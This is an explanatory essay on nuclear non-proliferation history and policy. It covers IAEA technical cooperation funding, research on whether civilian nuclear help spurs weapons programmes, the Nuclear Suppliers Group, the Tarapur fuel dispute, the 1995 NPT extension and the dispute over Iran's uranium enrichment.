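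Donors can also give extra-budgetary money, which is outside both budgets and usually goes to projects or themes the donor picks. The best-known channel is the Peaceful Uses Initiative, which the United States launched in 2010 with a pledge of $50 million towards a goal of $100 million over five years. This money matters because the Board approves more projects than the fund can support, so a state can get a sound project through the whole process and still receive nothing. The IAEA marks the projects without money as "footnote a/" projects, and they wait for a donor. Some remain on its *List of Unfunded/ Partially Funded Regional Technical Cooperation Projects*.

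### What members paid

The target has grown slowly. It was $74.75 million in 2004 (IAEA, 2005) and about $80 million in 2007. The figures for the last decade come from the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), which covers the latest year with full accounts.

| Year | Fund target (€ million) | Share of target paid | Extra-budgetary money (€ million) | All resources (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
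| 2015 | 69.8 | 94.1% | 11.9 | 78.9 |
| 2016 | 84.5 | 93.5% | 18.7 | 101.6 |
| 2018 | 85.7 | 92.6% | 17.2 | 100.7 |
| 2020 | 88.1 | 92.4% | 44.1 | 129.1 |
| 2022 | 91.1 | 97.7% | 35.6 | 129.6 |
| 2024 | 96.0 | 95.0% | 34.1 | 135.4 |

Members paid at least 92 per cent of the target in each of these ten years, and almost 99 per cent in 2017, which is a good record for a voluntary fund. But the members who pay most also have a large say in the target, and they have kept it modest. Between 2016 and 2024 the target rose by about 14 per cent while consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly a quarter, so the fund lost about a tenth of its buying power even though members nearly met the target.

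Of the 177 members with a share to pay into the fund in 2024, 111 paid it in full, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. Most of the 50 were poor countries whose shares were tiny. The fund fell about €4.8 million short, and Spain accounted for two-fifths of that. Spain had pledged less than a quarter of its share and had paid nothing by the end of the year. Some poor members paid more than their share, including Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which each paid more than five times theirs.

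Extra-budgetary money made up 15 per cent of all resources in 2015 and 25 per cent in 2024. The United States and Japan supplied nearly three-quarters of the new extra-budgetary money in 2024. China supplied none, though it paid almost all of its large share of the fund. Recipients also contribute some of the money. Malawi received the most for national projects in 2024, €5.3 million, nearly all of it extra-budgetary. At the start of that year the IAEA was holding €3.4 million that Malawi's own government had contributed, so a good part of the €5.3 million was probably Malawi buying equipment and services through the agency rather than receiving aid.

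### What the money bought

The IAEA's Director General told the Board that the programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, 36 of them among the least developed. It had supported 122 in 2007. Spending in 2024 totalled €137.3 million, with a little more than half going to equipment and other purchases and the rest to experts, training and meetings.

Health and nutrition received 30 per cent of the money, food and agriculture 21 per cent, training and nuclear knowledge management 16 per cent, and safety and security 15 per cent. Energy, which includes advice to countries planning nuclear power, received 5 per cent, or €7.3 million worldwide. In Africa, energy received less than 4 per cent and health almost half.

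Electricity, the special purpose Eisenhower had in mind for the agency in 1953, is therefore a minor part of its help. Members paid €91.2 million into the fund for 2024, an average of about €604,000 for each of the 151 recipients. That is less than hospitals often pay for one radiotherapy machine. Bangladesh, one of the recipients, agreed to pay Russia $12.65 billion for two power reactors at Rooppur, or a little under €6 billion each. At the 2024 level, the entire fund would take more than sixty years to pay for one of them.

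The comparison is partly unfair because the programme was never meant to buy power stations. A country buying one also needs trained regulators and a plan for its waste, and the IAEA's fund can afford to help with both. Other help, such as radiotherapy in a country that had none or a method for keeping tsetse flies off cattle, can do more good than a few hundred megawatts of electricity. But countries that wanted nuclear electricity had to get it by other means. Bangladesh borrowed 90 per cent of the price of its plant from Russia, so it depends on one supplier for both the reactors and the loan.

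### What recipients say, and what changed in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 the G-77 and China (2026), a coalition of developing countries, told the Board that the programme's resources were still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". NPT members adopted that phrase in the action plan of their 2010 review conference, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which overlaps heavily with the G-77, uses it in its papers for such conferences. The coalition complains that the number of recipients keeps rising without a matching rise in money or staff, and that the gap looks worse when compared with the agency's spending on work other than promotion. It also objects to the growing reliance on extra-budgetary gifts, which donors can stop at any time.

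Beyond the dispute over money, the G-77 and China want help to come without political conditions, and they reject the idea that a country should have to meet nuclear security standards before receiving it. They also complained that some governments delay or refuse to export equipment for approved projects and deny visas to trainees. These refusals do not appear in the accounts as a failure to pay, but their effect on a laboratory waiting for equipment is much the same.

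The accounts support the coalition's complaint that funding is insufficient, because it has lost buying power, and much of its complaint that funding is unpredictable. Whether funding is "assured" is harder to judge, because members have paid most of the target every year although nothing obliges them to. Recipients seem to value the help. Tanzania, Serbia, Mali and Albania each put at least €300,000 of new money into their own projects in 2024. The G-77 and China also praised the agency's cancer programme, Rays of Hope, and its work on food in the same statements that made these complaints.

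Dependence on a few donors became more visible in 2025. In 2024 the IAEA allotted €15.4 million of new extra-budgetary money from the United States and €9.3 million from Japan. For 2025, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) described Japan as the programme's largest extra-budgetary contributor. The G-77 and China expressed concern that new extra-budgetary money and total new resources had both fallen that year. Japan could have overtaken the United States by giving much more, but a drop in American money is more likely because the total fell.

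States paid nearly all of the 2025 target for the fund itself. The G-77 and China put the share paid at 99.6 per cent, and Japan put it at 96.6 per cent. One of the two delegations probably got a digit wrong, but both figures are higher than the 2024 figure. The EU (2026) reported that its member states and the European Commission contributed more than €26 million in 2025. Japan had already paid its share of the 2026 fund when it announced another €7.9 million through the Peaceful Uses Initiative that year.

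A fall in new donations takes time to affect projects because the IAEA can draw on money it already holds. At the start of 2024 it had almost €60 million of uncommitted extra-budgetary money, €38 million of it from the United States. Governments can disrupt the programme just as much by paying their compulsory dues late. The IAEA reported that late payments in 2023 left it short of cash and made both its regular work and technical cooperation harder to plan.

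### The auditors' complaint

Donors have worried about where the help goes. American officials were supposed to check whether proposed projects might help a weapons programme. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Department of Energy and its laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals between 1998 and 2006 but had only the title for 1,519 of them (97 per cent). A reviewer can't tell from a title what equipment a project will deliver or which skills it will teach.

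GAO also objected to some of the recipients. Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States listed as state sponsors of terrorism, received more than $55 million between 1997 and 2007. India, Israel and Pakistan received help although they did not belong to the NPT. The IAEA did not require recipients to accept its full system of inspection. The auditors asked Congress to consider making the State Department withhold the American share of any help to the four listed states, or explain why it did not. The State Department opposed a requirement to withhold it.

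Helping non-parties to the NPT is a more serious problem for the bargain than helping the four listed states, which were parties and so covered by Article IV. Cutting those four off for reasons unconnected with nuclear weapons would have been the kind of condition the G-77 rejects. Pakistan, a non-party, received €1.3 million in national projects in 2024, more than any other country in Asia and the Pacific except Jordan. IAEA membership is enough to qualify, so a state can get help without renouncing nuclear weapons, and the help can do little to reward states that have renounced them.

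GAO reported that the IAEA had not updated its performance measures since 2002 and so could not show clearly what its projects achieved. The agency also had no policy for ending help to rich countries. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were still receiving national projects in 2024. The three together got only about €340,000, though, and Saudi Arabia alone paid in ten times that amount.

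The agency has sometimes refused requests for help. In 2006 it declined to help Iran with a heavy-water reactor near Arak. Iran said the reactor would produce medical isotopes, but the United States and other members feared that it would yield plutonium for weapons. That December the UN Security Council restricted nuclear help to Iran, and from then on the agency screened its Iranian projects case by case (IAEA, 2007). An earlier GAO review, in 1997, found that the vast majority of the agency's projects did not involve sensitive materials or technology.

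### Did peaceful help lead to bombs?

Researchers who study this usually treat each country in each year as one observation. They record how much peaceful nuclear help the country had received by then, and whether it started a weapons programme or got a bomb in the following years. They try to hold other influences constant, such as wealth, alliances and military threats.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) is the best-known study of this type. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that had received such help were more likely to begin a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced military threats. He argues that civilian cooperation gives a country engineers, materials and experience, which make its leaders more tempted to think they can build a bomb when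 a crisis comes. Fuhrmann found the link even for help that most suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists, and concluded that no nuclear assistance is free of proliferation risk.

Such an effect can look negligible in any one year but matter over decades. About a dozen governments began serious weapons programmes between 1950 and 2000, so in an average year the chance that a given country would start one was roughly one in 500. If peaceful help tripled that chance, the yearly risk would still be well under 1 per cent, and a supplier looking at any one deal could reasonably ignore it. But the risk over thirty years would be about 17 per cent instead of about 6 per cent. The small number of cases also weakens the evidence. Only seven states built a first bomb in that half-century, so coding one or two of them differently can change a result.

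Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor criticised Fuhrmann's article in a 2010 exchange in *International Security*, which had published it. The main issues were whether the correlation was causal and whether such different kinds of cooperation should be counted together. Signing an agreement also doesn't mean that anything was delivered under it. Fuhrmann defended his conclusion in a reply.

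Kroenig gave a rival account in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), which looked only at "sensitive assistance": help with designing or building a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help with plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. States that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar states that did not. France helped Israel build a reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona, and China gave Pakistan a bomb design. In Kroenig's view, the danger comes from this sort of help, and ordinary civilian cooperation adds little. Sensitive help doesn't guarantee success, though, since Libya bought centrifuges and a weapon design from the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and never came close to a bomb.

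*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) examined IAEA technical cooperation from 1971 to 2006. It found that states which received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to engage in weapons programmes. This is awkward for an agency that is supposed to prevent the spread of weapons, but the finding concerns a small part of its work. In 2024 all energy projects together received one euro in nineteen of technical cooperation spending, so the fuel cycle received at most that share.

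Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is more reassuring. Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons than countries without them. He accepts that a power programme increases technical capacity, but argues that it also draws attention from foreign suppliers and intelligence services, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and gives the government more to lose from sanctions. In 1976, for example, South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plutonium plant under American pressure that included threats to the financing of its power reactors.

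Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Miller studied power programmes, while Fuhrmann studied agreements that also covered research reactors and training, which countries often obtained long before they had any nuclear electricity. Israel has never had a nuclear power station, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor. Early, loosely supervised help with research may well have been riskier than a large commercial power station with many foreign contractors.

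### The selection problem

All of these studies face the same difficulty because governments do not receive nuclear help at random. A state that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for reactors and training. If it then starts a weapons programme, the data will show that the help came first, even if the state would have started the programme without it.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 10 of 100 countries privately want the bomb. Eight of those 10 ask for and receive fuel-cycle help, as do 18 of the other 90. Suppose also that the help has no effect. Of the 26 countries that received help, 8 want the bomb (31 per cent), compared with 2 of the 74 that did not (3 per cent). Recipients are more than ten times as likely to want the bomb, but only because countries that wanted it were more likely to ask for help.

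The IAEA programme is particularly prone to this problem because governments choose their own projects. Iran, for example, had started building the Arak reactor before it asked the agency for help. Suppliers also choose whom to help. In another 2009 article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann found that states tend to give civilian nuclear help to their allies and to the enemies of their enemies. Such countries are in dangerous regions and might want a bomb for that reason alone.

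Researchers can reduce the distortion by controlling for threats and alliances, and by counting only help that came before the weapons programme. But they cannot observe a leader's private intentions, and a government may want a bomb for years before it does anything that a historian could date. A cleaner test would need something that changed how much help a country received but was unrelated to its interest in weapons, which is hard to find because nuclear trade is so political. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) gives a further reason for caution. Bell tested the main explanations scholars had proposed, mostly by how well they predicted cases outside the data used to estimate them, and found that they predicted poorly.

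The best-supported finding is that sensitive assistance helps states build nuclear weapons. States that sought such help were certainly more likely to want weapons already, but records of individual programmes help show whether it made them more likely to succeed, because they describe what was handed over and how engineers used it. The claim that ordinary civilian cooperation makes states want a bomb is much weaker. It may be true in some countries, but the statistics cannot separate this effect from a desire that already existed.

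The practical advice on fuel-cycle help from the IAEA is almost the same whether the help causes weapons programmes or only attracts governments that want them. The agency should give less of it if it causes them, and if it attracts them, a request is a warning and someone should read the full proposal. Neither is a reason to cut the cancer treatment and pest control on which the agency spends most of its money.

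## 1974 to 1995: suppliers narrow what they will sell

### The device from a peaceful reactor

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran. Its plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, which can sustain a chain reaction only if a material such as heavy water slows the neutrons. The United States supplied the heavy water. As the reactor ran, some of the uranium turned into plutonium, which Indian chemists separated from the used fuel. According to Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986), no other country had made an atomic bomb from materials it had imported for peaceful purposes.

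India had promised in 1956 to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes. In 1970, American officials told India that they would not consider making plutonium for "peaceful" explosions a peaceful use, and India disagreed, according to Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a State Department cable from the day of the test. Schneider did not accuse India of deceit, because it had only ever said that it was studying such explosions. He cited a 1972 opinion from Canada's atomic regulator that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and write it off as processing losses. Both suppliers therefore knew before the test that India interpreted its promise more loosely than they did, but their agreements gave them little power to enforce their own interpretation.

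### The trigger list and the London Club

Some exporters had begun to coordinate before the test. Article III of the NPT requires safeguards on certain exports but does not define the equipment it covers. From 1971 fifteen states met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a definition. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, their list is called a "trigger list" because exporting a listed item triggers IAEA inspection. Buyers also had to keep the material out of explosives and could not re-export listed items to a non-nuclear state that refused safeguards.

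The list left out technology, such as the know-how for building an enrichment plant. It also did not bind France, a large exporter that had refused to sign the NPT and could undercut the other exporters. After the Indian test, Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, decided to bring the main exporters together in a small, secret meeting. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) follows the talks through State Department records. French diplomats worried that countries without a nuclear industry would see the group as a "cartel" of those that had one. Kissinger won France over in April 1975 by promising that the group would decide by consensus, meet in confidence and leave existing contracts alone. India later asked for the same protection for its own fuel contract but did not get it.

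Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union met in London that month, so the group was at first nicknamed the London Club. It later became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In November 1975 its members agreed on guidelines, which had no force in international law. Each member would apply them through its own export licences. Members would sell listed items only under IAEA safeguards, and the list now included technology for enrichment and for reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. They would also "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. A country that bought an enrichment plant would have to agree not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent.

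Canada wanted to go further and sell only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all their nuclear plants, not just imported ones. France objected that this would impose the NPT on countries that had rejected it. The group could act only by consensus, so it left full-scope safeguards out. It also left out dual-use equipment, which has ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones. In 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered that A. Q. Khan's network was trying to buy inverters, a dual-use item, to run centrifuges.

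The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting because of internal disagreements and did not resume regular meetings until 1991, after the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. In 1992 it added rules for dual-use goods and made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, though it exempted India from that condition in 2008.

### Tarapur: a thirty-year guarantee

Tarapur, on the coast north of Bombay, was India's first nuclear power station. General Electric built its two 210-megawatt reactors, which began commercial operation in 1969. They needed low-enriched uranium, which India did not make. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply it for thirty years. India promised to use no other enriched uranium in the station until 1993 and accepted safeguards there, which the IAEA took over in 1971.

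This was a much firmer promise than Article IV because it specified the supplier, the product and the term. India had also given up the right to buy elsewhere, which made the American guarantee more important. Although the plutonium in the 1974 device came from CIRUS, not Tarapur, American officials changed their licensing procedures in 1975 and shipments to Tarapur slowed. A consignment due in September 1977 stayed in the United States while Congress debated a non-proliferation bill, according to the record of India's lower house, the Lok Sabha (1978).

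President Carter told the Indian parliament in January 1978 that the fuel for Tarapur would arrive. In March Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required full-scope safeguards in any non-nuclear state that wanted American nuclear fuel, even under existing agreements, after a grace period of about two years. India argued that one country's domestic law could not change an agreement between two governments. Carter was more cautious when the Indian prime minister visited Washington in June. Their joint statement, which Basu quotes, promised only to make every effort "consistent with American law" to keep Tarapur supplied.

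The Act let the President overrule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issued export licences, unless both houses of Congress voted to block him. Carter overruled the Commission in April 1978 to release about seven tons of uranium to India, and a resolution to stop him failed in the House by 227 votes to 181. The dispute was over inspection of India's other plants. The IAEA had been responsible for inspecting the Tarapur reactor for seven years, although the League of Conservation Voters' *Uranium Export to India* (1978), which supported the resolution, said that India would not let other nations inspect it.

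In May 1980 the Commission unanimously refused two more licences. Carter and the State Department thought India had applied early enough to fall within the grace period, and in June he authorised the export of 39,718 kilograms of fuel. Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, argued that a refusal would set back non-proliferation, because India could say that the United States had broken the agreement and would then consider itself free to reprocess the American fuel it already had. He also wanted India's friendship after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The House voted 298 to 98 to stop the shipment, but the Senate let it through by 48 votes to 46, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

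In April 1981 India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament that the 1979 shipment of American nuclear fuel had arrived but the 1980 one had not (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). He said American negotiators had told India that their laws left no hope of further fuel, and had suggested "an amicable termination" of the supply agreement. He also said some of the delays were so long that they almost amounted to default.

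In July 1982 the Reagan administration proposed that France replace the United States as fuel supplier under the 1963 agreement, as Rao told India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1982), that October. French fuel arrived in May 1983. France could sell the fuel because it did not yet require all of India's nuclear plants to be inspected. The new arrangement kept Tarapur's safeguards in place and released the United States from its duty to supply. *Making A Mess*, an Indian editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, complained that India had agreed to this without first settling whether it could reprocess the used fuel.

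The United States also withheld spare parts. In 1983 Secretary of State George Shultz promised to supply safety-related components if India could not get them elsewhere, but Business India (1993) reported that the embargo had cut each reactor's output from 210 megawatts to 160.

France stopped deliveries when the agreement ran out in October 1993. It had joined the NPT the year before, and the suppliers now required full-scope safeguards. Some Indian officials thought France was trying to make India sign the treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). China, which was not yet in the suppliers' group, sold India fuel in 1995.

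*Tarapur*, a legal brief by the Wisconsin Project, an American non-proliferation group, argued that India had broken the agreement and that Washington could lawfully suspend the French shipments. It also warned that India held that the restrictions on Tarapur's plutonium would expire in 1993. The United States had an obvious reason not to help a country that had tested a bomb and refused inspection elsewhere, but it applied that reason to Tarapur, where India had accepted inspection.

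India belonged to no treaty that promised it peaceful help, so the American failure to supply Tarapur was at most a breach of contract, not of Article IV. The case still matters for any assurance of supply, because the American promise was specific and legally binding, and two presidents wanted either to keep it or to find a substitute. It failed because Congress could change the conditions for every future licence. India got its fuel because another supplier had different rules, and lost it when the suppliers' rules converged.

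### The fuel cycle evaluation, 1977 to 1980

By 1977 American allies were worried as well. The Carter administration opposed commercial reprocessing because it put plutonium into ordinary trade, while Britain, France, West Germany and Japan were investing in it. Japan needed American consent to reprocess American-origin fuel, and had to negotiate for months before starting its new plant at Tokai.

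In October 1977 the United States invited governments to Washington to study the problem together. Forty countries and four international organisations attended the conference that set up the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, according to the IAEA's *INFCE summary volume* (1980). Eight working groups studied the steps from uranium supply to waste and the risk that each step would help spread nuclear weapons. One group dealt with long-term assurances of supply. The groups met 134 times in two years, by the IAEA's count, and *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980) reports that 519 experts from 46 countries took part.

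About 60 governments adopted the reports of the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) in Vienna in February 1980. The evaluation was a study and was not binding. Its recommendations differed from American policy, and advocates of reprocessing soon cited them. An MP asked in the House of Commons whether they had vindicated Britain's position on reprocessing (Hansard, 1980). Hanrahan's *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission a reply to people who claimed that the United States had accepted the passages favourable to reprocessing. Soviet participants thought the evaluation had strengthened the position of nuclear power without reaching any unexpected conclusions, according to *State of and problems in the nuclear power fuel cycle* (Morozov, Troyanov and colleagues, 1980).

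The evaluation probably helped somewhat, since it gave buyers and sellers the same technical material and let countries outside the London Club take part. But the dispute was about who could change the terms of supply, which more engineering data could not resolve.

### The Committee on Assurances of Supply, 1980 to 1987

In 1980 the IAEA's Board set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply, open to all the agency's members. The committee was to find ways, consistent with non-proliferation, to make nuclear supply more predictable over the long term. Buyers and sellers now had a forum to negotiate the principles directly.

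The committee spent its first two sessions on procedural matters such as how to rotate the chair and distribute documents, and agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus, according to a United Nations paper. At the third session it adopted a provisional list of eight headings, the main one being "principles of international co-operation". According to the IAEA's record of its 1987 general conference, a delegate complained that the committee had not succeeded after more than five years of work. The committee stopped work that year without agreeing on the principles.

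The most likely reason is that buyers and suppliers wanted incompatible guarantees. After Tarapur, buyers wanted suppliers to promise not to add conditions once a contract was in force, but after the Indian test, suppliers wanted to remain free to do so if a customer's conduct alarmed them. Several suppliers also wanted full-scope safeguards, which India and other IAEA members outside the NPT were certain to refuse. Decisions required consensus, so any of them could block one.

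The pressure to compromise also eased. Uranium prices fell in the early 1980s and electricity companies cancelled reactors, so fewer governments feared running out of fuel. Suppliers had little reason to accept binding duties towards customers who could already buy fuel easily.

### Whether the suppliers broke the promise of exchange

Developing states objected both to the suppliers' rules and to how the suppliers had made them. Article IV promised the "fullest possible" exchange, but a closed group of exporters had decided how much was possible. A country that had renounced the bomb and opened all its plants to inspectors could still find that nobody would sell it an enrichment plant, because the guidelines' call for restraint did not exempt NPT members. Yet in 1975 West Germany agreed to sell reactors, enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, which had refused to sign the treaty.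 The Brazilian deal shows why people believed the delegate who spoke in 1987, who exaggerated in saying that the more developing countries fulfilled their obligations under treaties such as the NPT, the less they benefited.

The suppliers gave their guidelines to the IAEA to publish partly to dispel talk of a "secret cartel". In the accompanying letters, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), they acknowledged the need to develop nuclear power and to take safeguards out of "the field of commercial competition". Italy added that the guidelines could not limit its rights and obligations under Article IV, which suggests that it saw a possible conflict between the two.

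The suppliers replied that Article IV obliges no one to sell a particular item. A government that sells reactors but refuses to sell a reprocessing plant still takes part in the exchange, and Articles I and III do not allow it to ignore the risk of a bomb. Common rules could also increase trade, since a careful exporter no longer had to fear losing orders to a careless one. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* presents the guidelines as a means of fulfilling the duty to cooperate.

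The suppliers have the better argument about any single refusal, because Article IV is worded too loosely to give a state the right to a particular machine. But Articles I and III support them less than they claimed. Article I binds only states with nuclear weapons, so it placed no duty on Canada, Japan or West Germany. An exporter satisfies Article III once inspectors cover the item. Neither article requires anyone to refuse an NPT member a safeguarded enrichment plant. The stronger reason to refuse is the practical risk that a government could leave the treaty on three months' notice and keep the plant. The treaty left governments to weigh that risk, and in the London Club only the sellers did so. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, outsiders must be able to contest an institution's terms, so this was a weakness even if every refusal was prudent.

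### The extension of 1995

The NPT had an initial term of 25 years. Article X required a conference at the end of that term, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. States without nuclear weapons could therefore use the decision to bargain with the nuclear-weapon states over how well they had kept their promises.

Delegates from 175 of the 178 parties met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995, according to the Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995). Canada's draft for indefinite extension eventually had 111 sponsors, as the plenary record of the NPT Review Conference (1995) shows. Indonesia and thirteen other states supported a rolling extension in 25-year periods. The majority could have won a vote, but many northern governments feared that a contested vote would weaken the treaty's authority. On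 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, the other states obtained a stronger review process, a resolution on the Middle East and a set of Principles and Objectives on disarmament and non-proliferation.

Six paragraphs of the Principles cover peaceful uses (reproduced in Federation of American Scientists, 1996). They reaffirm the inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy and state that undertakings to facilitate the fullest possible exchange "should be fully implemented". Treaty members without nuclear weapons should receive preferential treatment, with particular attention to developing countries' needs. Governments should promote transparency in export controls. The last two paragraphs cover nuclear safety and attacks on nuclear facilities.

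Some of the wording favoured the suppliers. The Principles tied the right to peaceful energy to safeguards by adding Article III to its conditions. The conference also endorsed the suppliers' 1992 policy of requiring full-scope safeguards, though this helped NPT members in one respect, because countries outside the treaty could no longer expect to buy on easier terms. The promise of preference for members was weaker in practice, since the IAEA went on helping states outside the treaty.

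The New York conference failed to agree on a final declaration because of disagreement over disarmament. Peaceful uses were a smaller issue. No country attacked that part of the bargain in the general debate, according to the Acronym Institute, although delegates argued fiercely over export controls and Iran won the right to raise them in several committees.

By accepting indefinite extension, the non-nuclear states gave up the chance to make the treaty's survival depend on how well the others kept their promises. The extension was legally permanent, while the Principles were only politically binding. Threatening to let the treaty lapse would have been difficult, since a lapse would also have freed their neighbours to build bombs. But a fixed term would have made the suppliers defend their record before each renewal, and with a 25-year term the next decision would have been due in 2020. After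 1995 a dissatisfied state could still block a final document at a review conference or withdraw on its own, but the treaty would continue.

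## 2002 to 2026: the dispute over enrichment

The 1995 conference made the NPT permanent but did not settle which nuclear plants members could build. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, south of Tehran. Iran's safeguards rules at the time required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret may not have broken any rule. But IAEA inspectors then found earlier work that Iran should have reported, including centrifuge tests with uranium and a shipment of uranium from China in 1991. Iran's government replied that Natanz would make fuel for power stations, and that Article IV gave Iran the right to make its own fuel.

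### One plant, two products

About one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235. Reactor fuel needs about one in 25, or 4 per cent. Ignoring losses, an enrichment plant that starts with 140 atoms must remove 115 of the other 139 to make fuel. To reach the 90 per cent used in bombs, it must remove nearly all of the remaining 24. At 60 per cent, fewer than two of the original 140 atoms are left. Most of the sorting is therefore done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station.

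Power stations also need far more enriched uranium than bombs do. A plant big enough to fuel one large reactor could instead make material for about twenty bombs a year. Inspectors can measure the output of the machines and would probably notice a change quickly. But a government that had a large stock of fuel-grade uranium and expelled the inspectors might need only weeks or months to make enough material for a bomb, leaving other governments little time to respond.

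Iran had only one nuclear power station under construction, at Bushehr, and Russia was going to supply its fuel, so other governments asked why Iran needed Natanz. Iranian officials answered that foreign suppliers had let them down before. In the 1970s the Shah's government lent money to Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and bought an indirect 10 per cent stake. Iran stopped paying after the 1979 revolution, later asked for its uranium and never received any.

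### Does Article IV include a right to enrich?

The case for such a right starts with the word "production" in Article IV. Article III also provides for inspectors to follow fissionable material while states are producing it, and lets exporters sell production equipment to states without nuclear weapons, under safeguards. The drafters therefore seem to have expected some of those states to run production plants. In 1968 William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, told the Senate that safeguarded enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have all enriched uranium as treaty members without nuclear weapons, and in 2010 the members agreed to respect each country's choices about its fuel cycle.

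American officials later took a narrower view. Wendy Sherman, who led the American team in talks with Iran, told the Senate in 2013 that Article IV does not mention enrichment. Those who deny a right to enrich add that a plant with no plausible civilian customer is evidence of an attempt to make a weapon, which Article II forbids. They also argue that letting every member build up to the last step before a bomb would undermine the treaty's purpose, because inspections would give the others very little warning.

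Lawyers distinguish a liberty, which means that no rule forbids an act, from a claim, which obliges someone else to help. Judging by the wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and what states have done since 1970, a member in good standing probably has the liberty to enrich under safeguards, but it has no claim that obliges anyone to sell it centrifuges. The UN Security Council can also restrict the liberty, because under the UN Charter its orders prevail over rights in other treaties. In 2006, after the IAEA had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the Council ordered it to suspend enrichment. Iran called the order unlawful and went on enriching.

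### The 2015 agreement

Iran and six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 without settling whether Iran had a legal right to enrich uranium. The text refers to Iran's right to "nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" and never to a right to enrich, but it allowed Iran to enrich within limits. For ten years Iran could run 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge, and for fifteen years it could enrich no higher than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Other countries lifted sanctions in return. Once the limits had expired, the powers would treat Iran's programme like that of any other member without nuclear weapons.

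The parties added that the agreement set no precedent for other states or for rights under the NPT. Iran's leaders could therefore say at home that the world had accepted their enrichment, while the American government could say that it had recognised no right to enrich. This was a sensible way to postpone the dispute over whether such a right existed. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

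The bargain depended on sanctions relief, which a later American president could withdraw. President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching to 60 per cent by 2021. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the agreement to bring back the earlier Security Council resolutions, including the order to suspend enrichment. Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was valid.

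### Fuel in place of a plant

Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA when the dispute began, thought the problem was larger than Iran. In 2003 he proposed putting enrichment and reprocessing under multinational control, and the next year he appointed an expert group led by Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the agency's safeguards department. The group's report of February 2005 set out several ways for countries to get fuel without each building its own plant. Suppliers could offer stronger long-term contracts, the IAEA could guarantee supply, and governments could turn national plants into jointly owned ones or build new plants together. The experts accepted that making any of this compulsory would change the scope of Article IV.

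Governments took up the guarantee, the easiest of these ideas because it left existing plants alone. Under a March 2010 agreement with the IAEA, Russia set aside 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia at its own expense, enough for about two full loads of a 1,000-megawatt reactor. If a customer loses its supply for political reasons, the IAEA can ask Russia to release the material, and the customer pays the market price.

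The IAEA has had its own reserve, the Low Enriched Uranium Bank, since 2019. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million for it in 2006 with the backing of the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments contributed another $100 million. The United States gave about $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan offered a site at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, in the east of the country. The bank holds 90 tonnes, enough for roughly one full load of a large reactor.

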